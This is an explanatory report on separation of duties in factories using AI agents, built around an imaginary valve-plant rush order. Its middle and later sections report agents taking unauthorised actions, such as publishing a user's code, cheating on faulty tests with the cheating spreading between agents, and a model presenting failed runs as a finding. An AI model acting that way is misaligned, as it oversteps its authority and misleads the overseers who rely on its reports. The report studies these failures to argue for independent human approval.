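# Separation of duties and human approval in factories that use AI agents

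## How a factory makes decisions and where AI agents take part

Separation of duties means dividing a sensitive task so that no single party can complete it alone. Factories apply it, more or less formally, to decisions that are expensive or dangerous to get wrong. For example, the team that builds a batch does not usually decide whether it is fit to ship, and a buyer who finds a cheaper material usually cannot change the engineering drawing to allow it.

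In 2026 several large manufacturers began to involve AI agents in factory decisions. An agent here is software built on a language model that reads plant data, plans steps and calls other systems to carry them out. From one request, it can produce a plan that several departments would otherwise have worked out together. How the factory divides its decisions determines which parts of that plan need a person's decision, and who that person is.

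### One order, five systems

This example uses an imaginary plant that makes industrial valves, and all its numbers are illustrative. A customer asks for 200 valves in six weeks, and a sales coordinator enters the order in the enterprise resource planning system (ERP), the business software that holds orders, prices, stock and purchasing. The ERP's planning run subtracts the valves already in stock and breaks the rest down into bodies, stems, seals and bolts. It then counts back from the delivery date, using each part's lead time, to set the latest date to buy the part or start making it. The run produces purchase orders and work orders. A work order is an instruction to make a quantity of product or do a maintenance job.

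The list of parts comes from the product lifecycle management (PLM) system, where engineers keep drawings, bills of materials and permitted materials, each with a revision number. If an engineer changes the seal, the plant's staff need to know which valves they built to the old drawing and which to the new one.

On the shop floor, the manufacturing execution system (MES) sends jobs to the work stations in sequence, displays the instructions, and records who built which valve, on which machine and from which batch of seals. If a supplier reports a bad batch, the factory can use these records to find the affected valves.

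Each valve then goes to a test bench, where a technician pressurises it and measures any leak. The computerised maintenance management system (CMMS) holds the dates for the bench's own maintenance and calibration. The test results go into the quality management system (QMS), along with the inspection plan, any defects and the certificates the customer wants. The finished lot stays on hold in the QMS until an authorised person changes its status to released. The warehouse ships it only after that.

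In real plants, the division between systems is less neat. Many keep inspection results in the MES or run quality as a module of the ERP, and a small plant may plan its maintenance in a spreadsheet. A system's name matters less than whether it is the system of record, the one whose entry counts as the official state of an order, lot or design. If the QMS is the system of record for lots, a lot it lists as on hold is on hold even if it is marked good on the whiteboard.

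### Four decisions and their owners

Quality release is the decision that a finished lot meets its requirements and may leave the plant's control. The quality manager is normally responsible for this decision and faces pressure to keep output up, because the plant has not booked the revenue from a lot that is still on hold at the end of the month.

A schedule commitment is a promise of a delivery date or quantity to a customer or another plant. Sales wants the date that wins the order, but the supply-chain planner, who normally owns the commitment, has to consider whether the plant can meet it.

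The production manager usually sets work-order priority, which determines which job goes first. Moving one job up the queue pushes others back. Maintenance jobs are also work orders, but they belong to the maintenance manager, and they tend to get postponed because of the pressure to keep machines producing.

An engineering change is a controlled change to a product's design, materials, process or documents. The design engineer is responsible for it, often together with a review board. Purchasing and production push for a substitute whenever a part is late or a cheaper one is available.

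Job titles vary from plant to plant. The division of duties is clearest for release and design changes, where the person who benefits most from an approval is usually not the one who gives it. The division is less strict for delivery dates and job sequence, and in a small plant one person may handle both.

### What an agent adds to ordinary automation

Factories used a lot of automation long before language models. A controller closes a clamp when a sensor trips. The ERP system runs the same calculations every night. A scheduling optimiser searches thousands of job sequences for the one with the fewest late jobs. An engineer has defined each system's inputs, outputs and criteria for a good answer in advance, and the software mostly stays within its own area.

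An agent gets a goal in ordinary language and works out the steps itself. It can query the ERP for stock, read a technician's free-text note in the CMMS, run the optimiser as one of its tools, and search the PLM for another part when the first is in short supply. Nobody specifies these steps in advance, and the same request on another day may produce different ones. Agents are useful because they can work across systems, but this also means their plans can cross boundaries between different teams' areas of responsibility, which older software rarely did.

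How much that matters depends on what the agent may do with each system of record. It matters least when the agent only reads. Snowflake's *Build a Multi-Domain Operations Agent with Semantic Views and Cortex Agents* demonstrates such an agent on synthetic data. The agent answers questions about 540 production runs at three sites, including one where a machine performed badly for a week in February. It reports output, rejects and downtime, backs every number with a query, and leaves diagnosing the cause to the responsible staff.

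Some agents go further and recommend what to do. The chipmaker NVIDIA describes an agent that takes a single alarm with its sensor data, collects the history, the plant's playbooks and similar past cases, and runs specialist checks such as anomaly detection. It then returns an observation, a likely root cause, a remedy and a recommended action. This output changes nothing in the plant until somebody acts on it.

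An agent writes when it changes the official entry itself, such as the date on the order, the sequence of jobs or the status of the lot. Product announcements sometimes do not distinguish between recommending and writing. In October 2026 Schneider Electric, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and NVIDIA announced agents for control-system monitoring, cybersecurity and energy use. According to Chemical Processing's *Schneider Electric, NVIDIA and HPE Develop Industrial AI Agents*, these agents will "recommend or initiate corrective actions" while plant personnel keep control of critical decisions. The difference between recommending and initiating an action matters when deciding where to require approval. NVIDIA's *How to Govern Autonomous Agents in Enterprise AI Factories*, a design for general enterprise computing rather than manufacturing plants, makes this distinction by requiring human approval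 for any action that changes the state of a system.

An agent that saves a draft work order writes to a database but changes nothing official, because the order remains a draft until a planner releases it. Changing a single status field in the quality management system (QMS), however, can allow an entire production lot to ship.

### Factory agents in 2026

In June 2026, NVIDIA announced its Factory Operations Blueprint (FOX), a reference design with software components that a manufacturer's developers adapt to their own plant. In November, NVIDIA was still taking requests for early access. The Taiwanese manufacturers Advantech, Foxconn, Pegatron and Wistron were the first to deploy agents based on it.

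The central agent is a factory manager, which consists of a language model, a software harness that lets the model call tools and keep a memory between tasks, and a runtime that enforces rules on what the agent may access. The manager agent hands work to specialist agents. NVIDIA (2026) describes one for visual inspection, one that directs a fleet of robots (so far shown in simulation) and one that searches machine data for the root cause of a fault. In NVIDIA's worked example, an optical inspection station on a circuit-board line raises an alert. The agents inspect the board again, have a robot carry it to rework, investigate the cause, and produce a report with the evidence and a recommended correction.

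Most of that is reading and recommending. Sending the board to rework is a disposition, which is a decision to release, hold, rework, accept as is, or scrap a lot or part. This one is inexpensive and fairly easy to undo. The blueprint leaves the developers who adopt it to define which decisions require operator review, so the plant has to decide whether a person sees this one first. An operator is a sensible reviewer for sending a board to rework, but would not normally have authority over a delivery promise or a drawing.

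According to the launch announcement, the manager agent can also find gaps in an AI model's accuracy, collect or generate new training data, retrain the model and put it back into production. If a plant uses such a model to find defects, retraining it can change the standard for passing products. Retraining then comes close to quality release, even though nobody has handled any particular lot.

Foxconn, the world's largest electronics manufacturer, is using FOX to build MoMClaw. According to NVIDIA, MoMClaw runs alongside live production and connects sensors, machine signals and other digital systems with hundreds of specialist agents. Plant managers and operators ask it questions in ordinary language and receive answers and action plans. Based on this description, it mostly reads data and recommends actions.

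At an August 2026 forum covered in 聯合新聞網's *用Factory GPT打造「AI老師傅」 鴻海拚複製全球工廠經驗* (2026), a technology director from the Foxconn chairman's office explained why the company is developing AI for its factories. Foxconn has more than 200 factories and is moving capacity to Vietnam, Mexico, India and the United States, but its experienced engineers do not always move with it. The company first turned its records of past faults into a knowledge tree that engineers search through a chatbot. It has since moved on to agents that help re-plan production lines and dispatch machines, an arrangement the director called "human-in-the-loop". The term does not specify which person is involved or whether that person can refuse.

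Other uses are narrower. Advantech has an agent that manages heating, ventilation and lighting in its own factories, and Siemens has built agents with FOX that simulate the effects of rush orders.

Several of the published gains are projections or estimates. Foxconn projects that MoMClaw will bring an 80% improvement in the time that root-cause analysis takes, a 15% rise in labour productivity and a 10% fall in machine failure rates. Advantech's 10% energy saving is also a projection, and Pegatron's 15% cut in the cost of redundant equipment is an estimate.

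Foxconn reports some results as already achieved. EconoTimes' *Foxconn Reports 2.48x Faster Training on DGX SuperPOD With DGX GB200 Systems* (2026), drawing on an NVIDIA case study, lists a 25% cut in scheduling labour and a 50% cut in the engineering work for injection-moulding changeovers. On one circuit-board line, Foxconn addressed more than 20 major causes of defects, with a correction rate above 90%. But 聯合新聞網's *鴻海進化 攜手輝達秀五大硬體實力* attributes the scheduling figure to an automated scheduling system, and the moulding figure comes from better machine settings. Neither account connects these gains to MoMClaw. *Foxconn expands AI deployment with smart manufacturing across sites worldwide* (Tu, 2026) describes the company's results in scheduling, moulding, machining and circuit-board assembly as initial.

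The strongest reported results are for inspection. NVIDIA's *pegatron scales factory operations with visual ai digital twins* reports that an AI-driven approach raised the accuracy of defect analysis at the manufacturer Kinsus from 76% to nearly 95%. NVIDIA also reports that an agent at Cooler Master found 99.6% of defects and cut the number missed by 78%. This is the nearest thing to a reported result for a factory manager agent, but the agent coordinates inspection and the building of inspection models and does not plan across departments.

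All of these figures come from the companies that make or use the systems. They suggest that tools with one well-defined job already produce returns, while the returns from agents that work across a whole plant are still mostly forecasts. None of the figures measures how often an agent's plan was wrong or how often a person caught the error.

### A rush order for 60 valves

On Tuesday morning, a customer whose production line is down asks the valve plant for 60 valves by Friday. The sales coordinator passes the request to the plant's agent, which has access to all five systems, and asks it to find a way to deliver on time.

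The agent finds enough bodies and stems in stock, but assembly is busy until Thursday night with 40 valves for another customer, due the following Monday. The pressure test bench is down all Thursday for maintenance and calibration. The drawing specifies fluorocarbon rubber seals, which are out of stock until next week, although the store has plenty of the same size in EPDM, a different rubber. The agent returns one plan with five steps.

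| Step in the plan | Kind of decision | Usual owner | System of record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise the customer 60 valves on Friday | Schedule commitment | Supply-chain planner | ERP |
| Build them ahead of the other customer's 40 | Work-order priority | Production manager | MES |
| Postpone the test bench's maintenance by a week | Work-order priority (maintenance job) | Maintenance manager | CMMS |
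| Fit EPDM seals in place of the specified ones | Engineering change | Design engineer | PLM |
| Release the lot once the last valve passes its pressure test | Quality release | Quality manager | QMS |

The steps depend on one another, even though each could seem reasonable alone. Plants often postpone maintenance by a week, for example. The plant can keep the Friday promise only if the other four steps go through. The seal is new to this valve, the bench that has to test it will be past its maintenance date, and the release depends on that bench's readings. EPDM also swells in mineral oil, which a few minutes under water pressure will not reveal, so the substitution may be harmless or serious depending on what the customer pumps through the valves. The plan also does not mention that the plant will break a promise to a second customer if the 40 valves now miss their Monday date.

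The sales coordinator, who asked for the Friday date, sees all this as a single plan with one button to approve it. None of the five decisions in the plan is the coordinator's to make.

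## What separation of duties means

Separation of duties assigns four duties to different parties: proposing an action, authorising it, carrying it out, and checking or recording the result. Without it, the sales coordinator, who most wants the Friday delivery, could approve the rush-order plan and so decide whether the valves were fit to ship.

The duties for one lot of 60 valves could be split among four parties. The production supervisor submits the lot as finished and asks for its release. The quality manager reads the test results and authorises the release in the QMS. The warehouse ships the lot. At the end of the month, an internal auditor compares the shipping records with the release records. A supervisor who wanted to ship an untested lot would need the quality manager to agree, and a warehouse that shipped a lot without a release would leave a mismatch for the auditor to find.

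Few plants keep all four duties apart for every decision. The quality manager's click usually both authorises the release and records it, which does little harm as long as someone else can inspect the record. Combining proposal and authorisation is more serious, because the supervisor would then be approving their own proposal. When an agent drafts the proposal, the person who instructed the agent counts as a proposer too.

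### From bookkeeping to computing

Bookkeepers divided work this way long before computers. A clerk who both receives customers' payments and keeps the ledger can pocket a payment and write off the debt. If one clerk handles the money and another keeps the ledger, the cash won't match the ledger after a theft.

The idea entered computer security as "separation of privilege", one of eight design principles that Saltzer and Schroeder set out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* in 1975. They wrote that a lock that needs two keys is more robust than one that opens for anybody with a single key. Their examples were a bank's safe-deposit box and a nuclear weapon that fires only if two people give the correct command. If different people, organisations or programs hold the two keys, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to open the lock.

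This principle does not define the keyholders' jobs. David Clark, of MIT, and David Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, addressed this in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). Military computer security was mostly about who may read a secret. They argued that businesses care more about who may change a record, since a false entry can cost them money or goods even if no secret leaks.

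Clark and Wilson described two defences. One is the well-formed transaction, which lets users change important data only through approved programs that keep the data consistent. The other is separation of duty. In their example, a company orders an item, records its arrival, records the invoice and authorises payment. An employee who can do all four steps can pay an invented supplier for goods that never existed. If a different person does each step, the records should match what happened unless some of the four conspire.

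Software alone cannot guarantee that match. In the valve plant, a program can block the release of a lot whose pressure readings are missing, but it cannot detect whether anybody pressurised the valves. Clark and Wilson also required that the people who certify a program not be the people who use it. Under that rule, the engineer who sets the test bench's pass limit should not also use the bench to pass valves.

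Their paper had a quick effect. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* covers a three-day meeting that government and professional bodies sponsored in October 1987 in response to it. (NIST is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.)

### Static and dynamic rules

A plant can write the separation between testing and release in two ways:

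- Static rule: nobody who may test valves may ever release a lot.
- Dynamic rule: nobody may release a lot that they tested.

If T is the set of people with the testing role and R is the set with the releasing role, the static rule is T ∩ R = ∅, so no one can hold both roles. The dynamic rule allows someone to hold both, but requires releaser(x) ∉ testers(x) for every lot x, so no one can release a lot they tested.

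Suppose Ana tests lot 31 and Ben tests lot 32. Under the static rule, neither may release anything, and both lots wait for the quality manager. Under the dynamic rule, if both are qualified to release, Ana may release lot 32 and Ben may release lot 31.

The static rule is easier to enforce and audit, because an auditor can check compliance from the list of roles alone. But it needs more staff, because neither the releaser nor the deputy can ever do testing. The dynamic rule can work with two cross-trained people, but Ana and Ben then depend on each other to pass their lots, so each has a reason to be lenient.

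It also requires the software to look up the lot's history as well as the user's role. In 1990 Nash and Poland, of the British firm Gamma Secure Systems, described a dynamic policy from real business practice that could not work with only the mechanisms in the US Defense Department's criteria for secure computers. They also examined a widely used product that protected financial transactions. It enforced a sensible separation of duty but failed to meet both those criteria and Clark and Wilson's rules.

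A plant that adopts a dynamic rule has to define "the same item" carefully. If a planner splits lot 31 into 31A and 31B and the QMS does not copy the test history to the new lots, the software will let Ana release them.

Either rule fails if people can change their own permissions. For example, a technician who is also the QMS administrator could take the releasing role for five minutes and then give it up. Saltzer and Schroeder illustrated this problem with a user named O'Hara. To find out whether O'Hara could reach a file, one must check whether O'Hara has access now, can change the list of people with access, or can change who controls that list.

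### Safeguards that resemble it

Least privilege, from the same 1975 list of principles, means giving every user and program only the access that the job requires. Suppose a technician in the valve plant can only use the test bench and change lot status in the QMS. If her job is to test and release valves, she has exactly the access she needs, but she can also release a lot she never tested. Separation of duties addresses this by limiting what one job may include, whereas least privilege only limits access to what the job, as the plant has defined it, requires.

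Dual authorisation, or two-person control, requires two authorised people to approve an action. Two production supervisors might run a job together, submit the finished lot and both sign its release. Neither could have released the lot alone, but the same two people proposed and authorised the release.

A second technician who retests every valve may well catch a misread gauge. But if the supervisor who submits the lot can also change its status to released, the lot can still ship after both technicians report a leak.

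"Human in the loop", the phrase Foxconn's director used, is the weakest requirement because any person can satisfy it. In the rush order, the coordinator's own click would be enough. Saltzer and Schroeder used a related term, "prescript", for a rule that someone must follow before gaining access, which creates an opportunity for human judgment, but their definition does not specify whose.

### The wording in two security standards

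The most detailed official wording is in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, usually known as SP 800-53. Under AC-5, its control on separation of duties, an organisation must "identify and document" the duties of individuals that require separation and "define system access authorizations to support separation of duties". The organisation chooses which duties to separate, so a factory could comply without mentioning quality release.

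The guidance under AC-5 adds that people who administer access should not also administer the audit functions, which partly addresses the O'Hara problem. It also advises organisations to look across all their systems when they write the policy, because a violation can span several of them. In the valve plant, one engineer might have the right to approve a new seal in the PLM and to release lots in the QMS. Each role would look legitimate within its own system, but together they would let the engineer approve a substitute seal and then release the valves that contain it.

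NIST treats dual authorisation separately, as enhancement AC-3(2). It tells organisations to enforce dual authorisation for the commands or actions they select, and explains that such mechanisms "require the approval of two authorized individuals to execute". It does not require both individuals to be different from the person who proposed the action.

IEC 62443, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, is a security standard specifically for industrial control systems. Part 3-3 sets the technical requirements for these systems and sorts them by security level (IEC, 2013). One requirement is support for dual approval of actions that could seriously affect the industrial process. The International Society of Automation (ISA) publishes the matching standard for individual components, 62443-4-2, which calls for "dual approval when action can result in serious impact on the industrial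 process". Its example is a change to a set point (the target value that a controller holds) in a critical process.

Both parts require dual approval only at security level 4, the highest, which assumes attackers with extensive resources, specialist skills and high motivation. Many plants will therefore never have to buy it, and some products lack it. WinCC OA's *IEC 62443 FR*, a compliance table for a plant-control program, lists dual approval as "Fail".

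Even where dual approval is available, it covers only part of the problem, because the requirement concerns what a control system must be able to do. In the valve plant, it would apply to the pressure setting of the test bench but not to a delivery promise in the ERP. The basic requirement that dual approval builds on is more relevant to everyday work. Control systems must check every user's permissions before acting, which lets a plant enforce segregation of duties. From level 2 upwards, ISA applies this to software processes as well as people.

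### What the split protects against

The classic purpose of separation of duties is to prevent fraud. A technician who is behind schedule could invent pressure readings, but would still need approval for the lot from a quality manager, who can ask for the bench's own log. NIST emphasises this purpose most. Its AC-5 control addresses the abuse of authorised privileges and is meant to reduce "the risk of malevolent activity without collusion".

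Separation also catches honest mistakes, which are probably more common in a factory than fraud. Saltzer and Schroeder's argument for requiring a second key covers accidents as well as deception. A technician may test 60 valves correctly and not notice that the assembler used seals from the wrong bin. Someone who compares the seal batch with the drawing might catch the mistake.

A third purpose is to keep conflicts of interest out of the decision. An older version of the NIST guidance, reproduced in Open Security Architecture's *AC-05 Separation Of Duties*, calls for organisations to separate duties "as needed to eliminate conflicts of interest". Even an honest production manager with a monthly target may believe that a borderline reading is good enough. Medicine makers must keep a quality unit independent of production for much the same reason.

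Each of these purposes requires something different of the second person. To stop fraud, that person must be outside the first one's influence. To catch errors, they need technical knowledge and something to check the proposal against. To avoid a conflict of interest, they must not benefit from approving it. A finance clerk would have no stake in this month's output but could approve the wrong seal without noticing the error. A senior assembler would recognise the seal but might share the production bonus. A plant that asks only for "a second signature" can easily get one from someone unsuited to the check.

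### Collusion, small sites and cost

Separation of duties assumes that the parties do not work together to defeat it. If the technician and the quality manager agree to ship untested valves, the QMS will contain two valid entries and no warning. NIST suggests that organisations rotate dual-authorisation duties to make this harder, and Clark and Wilson proposed choosing the people at random. Suppose five people are qualified to release a lot and one of them is the technician's accomplice. If one of the five is chosen at random for each lot, the accomplice will receive a given bad lot one time in five, and three bad lots in a row one time in 125. Random selection works only if the technician cannot withdraw a lot and resubmit it until the accomplice is chosen.

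Separation of duties can also fail without a conspiracy. Colleagues share passwords when someone is on holiday, or approve each other's work because refusing would be awkward. NIST warns that shared accounts weaken accountability. If three people use the login "QA1", the QMS cannot apply a dynamic rule to them, because its records don't show which of them tested the lot and which released it.

The main drawback of separating duties is the time it takes. If, for illustration, the valve plant finishes 20 lots a day and each independent review takes 15 minutes, the reviews take five hours of skilled work daily. Waiting for a reviewer may take longer than the review itself. A lot that passes its test on Friday evening sits until Monday if the only person who can release it has gone home. Delay can be dangerous in an emergency, so NIST tells organisations to consider the risk of dual authorisation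 where safety needs an immediate response, and ISA advises against dual approval for actions such as an emergency shutdown.

Small sites have a more basic problem, because a workshop with six employees may have only one person who understands the pressure test. They usually bring in a second party from elsewhere. The owner can approve releases, a quality manager at a sister plant can review the test records remotely, or an outside laboratory can test a sample. A dynamic rule helps if the workshop can train one more person. Mandatory holidays also help, since a colleague who takes over the work for two weeks may find something the regular employee hid or overlooked.

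When no second person is available in time, the workshop can let one person act alone and have someone else review the action afterwards. NIST describes a similar arrangement for emergencies, an "audited override" that only certain roles may use, under conditions the organisation sets in advance. A small plant could do this on a night shift by letting the technician release repeat orders of a standard valve. The QMS would log each release in a record the technician cannot edit, and the owner would read the log the next morning.

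Review after the fact can discourage abuse and uncover mistakes, but it does not prevent the first bad release. A company can often recover a wrong payment, but a leaking valve that a customer has already installed is much harder to recover. If the owner has time for only one check, doing it before shipment is usually more useful.

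## Why an agent's proposal needs an independent check

The sales coordinator in the valve plant now has a plan that would deliver 60 valves by Friday. The coordinator could read it, find it sensible and approve it. The case for making somebody else decide rests on four premises:

1. Agents' proposals are sometimes wrong, or go beyond what anyone authorised.
2. Whoever made a proposal is badly placed to notice what is wrong with it.
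3. A second party helps only if its errors differ from the proposer's.
4. Only a party that can refuse, and must answer for the result, completes the check.

If all four hold, the plan needs independent approval, which means approval by someone who did not propose it, does not answer to whoever did, and can check it against their own evidence.

### How often agents err or overstep

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, measured how often agents exceed their instructions. They collected 44 documented cases and used them to build AuthorizationBench, a set of 286 test tasks. Each task has an instruction, criteria for completing it, and a list of actions outside the assignment. In one task, a user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent finds the fix but also publishes the user's sensitive code in a forum reply.

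The researchers ran every task with four models, at two levels of reasoning effort, in three agent harnesses, for a total of 6,864 runs. Agents took at least one unauthorised action in 19.2% of runs, and the rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 configurations. The rate was nearly the same at low reasoning effort (19.3%) and high (19.1%). Of the runs that completed the task, 19.1% included an unauthorised action, so completing a task doesn't show that the agent took only authorised actions.

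The results on pressure are the most relevant to a factory, where a customer whose production line is down is an ordinary source of pressure. In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs under ordinary work pressure and in 17.6% when an attacker had planted malicious instructions.

Zhang and colleagues' finding that an instruction in ordinary language does not reliably keep an agent within its scope probably applies to factories too. A plant should not expect one run in five to go wrong, however, because they built the tasks from known failures, none of their ten domains is manufacturing, and each run had a five-minute limit. They also deliberately left the forbidden actions technically possible, whereas a plant can withhold the right to change a lot's status.

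An agent that stays within its scope can still be wrong. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave leading models samples of its own staff's work and graded the output as it would grade an employee's. The best two models met 65% of the requirements on average, and Epoch would have rejected or revised the work if a person had submitted it. The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as data analysis, than on open-ended ones that call for judgement. Research planning is very different from valve assembly, but the rush order also involves both kinds of task, since it requires counting the stems in stock, which is clearly defined, and deciding whether another rubber will do, which calls for judgement.

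A trial period without errors is weak evidence that an agent is reliable. If 2% of its proposals are wrong (an illustrative figure), a plant has a 36% chance of seeing no error in the first 50. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) likewise says that the absence of observed failures in the company's own tests does not establish reliability across settings.

### Why the proposer is badly placed to notice

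People usually make a mistake because of something they believe, and they still believe it when they reread their work. Agents can do this too. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment for Epoch, it set the limit on answer length too low, and 22% of the runs returned nothing. Hong and colleagues report that it then presented those failures as a key finding about the models under test.

There is also evidence that models favour their own work. *AI Self Preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* found that language models preferred résumés they had written to résumés by people or other models, even after controlling for quality. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the bias persists when a model marks against a rubric, and is stronger when the model recognises its own output. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) cites what is perhaps the finding closest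 to a plant's problem, in which models corrected errors from an outside source but left identical errors in their own output.

The size of this bias is in dispute. A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better, and *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) criticises early studies for not separating this from bias. In *Structured but Fragile* (2026), four models scored cybersecurity plans after the researchers swapped the labels naming each plan's author. Over 108 comparisons, seeing its own name on a plan changed the score a model gave by an average of zero. That test changed only the names, though, so it can't rule out a preference for familiar reasoning or style.

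An agent's proposal needs an independent check even if the agent's bias toward its own proposals turns out to be small. If an agent plans a rush order from an outdated stock figure and then rereads the plan, it will find that the plan agrees with that figure, so even an unbiased agent would miss the error.

### The objection that an agent has no interest of its own

Separation of duties developed to guard against people who might steal or who wanted to hit a monthly target. An agent earns no commission and has no job to lose, so guarding against its interests may seem odd.

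The target someone gives an agent biases its proposals much as an interest biases a person's, even though the agent doesn't want anything. The coordinator asked for a way to deliver on time. Fitting EPDM seals would achieve that, but waiting a week for the specified seals would not. An agent that ranks plans by delivery date will therefore tend to favor the same plan as the coordinator.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows how little it can take to make an agent cheat. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, so no correct program could pass it. The instructions banned tricks to get past the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Agents working alone broke the ban 7% of the time. Vaid then told other lone agents, in one sentence, that the system would accept code that passed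 the visible tests. The sentence promised no reward and did not lift the ban, but 30 of these 68 agents cheated. Among agents in teams that did not get the sentence and had no earlier work to look at, 4 of 68 cheated.

Cheating also spread among agents. When agents could see a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the shared record still cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked much better before the system had accepted a cheat than after. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat they saw had no label, and 82% did when it was labeled "accepted".

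All of these tasks were programming problems with a deliberate flaw, Vaid inserted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and most of the agents ran on a single model. Models also differed a lot, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. The percentages therefore can't be applied directly to a factory, but similar conditions can easily arise there. A Friday deadline that no proper plan can meet resembles the faulty test, and a file of earlier plans resembles the shared record. If planners accepted a postponed calibration last month, an agent that reads the file may propose another. A reviewer who refuses this week's postponement stops one plan, but agents may keep proposing others like it.

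The interests of the person giving the instructions also need examining. That person chooses the goal, decides what to leave out of the request, and can ask again after an unwelcome answer. Suppose one plan in 50 contains a mistake that makes a Friday deadline look achievable. A coordinator who keeps rejecting discouraging plans and makes ten attempts has about an 18% chance of getting such a plan, if the attempts are independent. Anyone who sees only that plan will take it for a neutral calculation.

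Whoever instructs an agent counts as a proposer. If an agent re-plans the shop floor every night without a request, the proposer is the person who set its standing target. If a manager agent hands part of a job to specialist agents, the proposer is still the person who started the job. A technician who installed the software or maintains its connections is not a proposer unless they also chose the agent's target.

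### When two parties make the same mistake

A second party can be honest, separate and still useless, if it goes wrong on the same items as the first. The arithmetic is simple. Let p be the share of proposals that are wrong, and q the share of items on which the checker errs, either by passing a wrong proposal or by refusing a sound one. A wrong proposal gets through when both err on the same item, which happens with probability

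P(both err) = pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two parties' errors. It is 0 if the errors are independent and rises as the parties more often make errors on the same items.

Suppose p = 2% and q = 10%, which are illustrative values, not measurements from a plant. If the errors are independent, both occur on 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002, or 0.2%, of items. If their correlation is 0.2, the second term adds 0.2 × 0.042 = 0.0084, so both occur on about 1.04% of items.

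| Correlation (ρ) | Wrong proposals that pass, per 1,000 | Share of the 20 wrong proposals that the checker catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 6.2 | 69% |
| 0.2 | 10.4 | 48% |
| 0.43 | 20.0 | 0% |

With these inputs, the correlation cannot exceed about 0.43, because at that point the checker already misses every wrong proposal. The checker errs on 10% of items in every row, so a plant that tracked only the overall error rate could not tell a good check from a worthless one.

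A more accurate checker can still miss more errors than a less accurate but independent one. If the plant halves the checker's error rate to 5% but the correlation between the checker's errors and the agent's stays at 0.2, about 7 wrong proposals per 1,000 still pass. An independent checker with a 10% error rate lets through 2.

No published table gives the right value of ρ, but there is good evidence that language models' errors are far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on questions both got wrong. Two related models from Meta chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time, and one pair from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, did so almost every time. More accurate models agreed more on their errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that, on a test of Colombian law, the models that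 failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model answered 98.4% of the questions correctly.

These agreement rates count only questions that both models got wrong, so they are not values of ρ. They matter most when a checker solves a problem from scratch and compares answers, because two matching wrong answers look like confirmation.

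People can also share an agent's errors. Suppose a clerk wrongly entered the EPDM seal in the PLM system as equivalent to the specified one. The agent reads that entry and proposes the substitution. A design engineer who checks only that entry will approve it, however experienced they are. An engineer who reads the seal maker's data sheet and asks the customer what fluid runs through the valves might catch the mistake.

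### Refusing, and answering for the result

If a checker can only comment, the proposer still makes the decision. The checker needs the power to refuse and must be able to use it in practice, so they should not report to the person whose plan they are judging.

Software can refuse in a narrow sense, so the power to refuse does not by itself require a person. The QMS can block a production lot that has no pressure readings, and a plant could let a reviewing agent trigger the same block.

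Answering for the result gives a person a reason to check an agent's proposal. A quality manager who releases leaking valves has to explain it to the customer and may lose the authority to release anything else, so the manager has reason to ask for the test bench's own log before signing. The customer also has someone who can explain the decision and change how the plant works. An agent loses nothing by being wrong, and although the company can retrain it or switch it off, a person has to decide to do that.

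Zhang and colleagues point out that in professional settings the user may have to answer for what the agent did. They start from a standard definition in American law, under which an agent acts on a principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control. If the person who instructed an agent is responsible for its proposal, then whoever set up a reviewing agent is responsible for its verdict. When the coordinator set up both agents, the proposal and the verdict are both the coordinator's decisions alone.

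This premise has the least experimental support of the four. None of the experiments here compares checkers who must answer for their decisions with checkers who need not. Requiring a signature also doesn't ensure accountability, since a manager who signs 200 approvals a day answers for them only formally. A reviewing agent with a low error rate may well be better than a tired person at checking cheap steps that are easy to undo, such as sending a circuit board to rework. For those steps, an accountable person can approve limits in advance, let the agent act within them, and answer for where they are set.

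AuthorizationBench offers some indirect support for leaving decisions with a person. Agents could consult a simulated user, and in 31.8% of runs they did so before finishing the task. They overstepped in 14.0% of those runs and in 21.6% of the others. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for the model, harness, reasoning effort and domain. But agents may ask more often in situations where they would have behaved well anyway. The simulated user also refused every out-of-scope proposal, whereas a planner with a customer on the phone might approve one.

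### Approving your own agent's draft, or its summary

Suppose the design engineer asks an agent to draft a change that allows EPDM seals, reads the draft closely and approves it. The engineer has the authority and knowledge to judge the change, but also chose its goal, so this is self-approval even though an agent wrote the draft. A second engineer or the review board should decide. The engineer's close reading still improves the proposal.

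The answer changes if the coordinator's agent suggested the seals. The design engineer did not ask for them and does not report to sales, so the engineer can approve or refuse them independently, even if the engineering department uses the same software. Dynamic separation of duties handles both situations, since it bars people only from approving their own items.

In the other difficult case, the right person reviews the proposal but has incomplete evidence. The agent tells the quality manager that assembly will fit a seal of the same size and that every valve will pass a pressure test before shipping. Both statements may be true, but the agent leaves out that the test bench will be past its maintenance date and that the new rubber swells in mineral oil.

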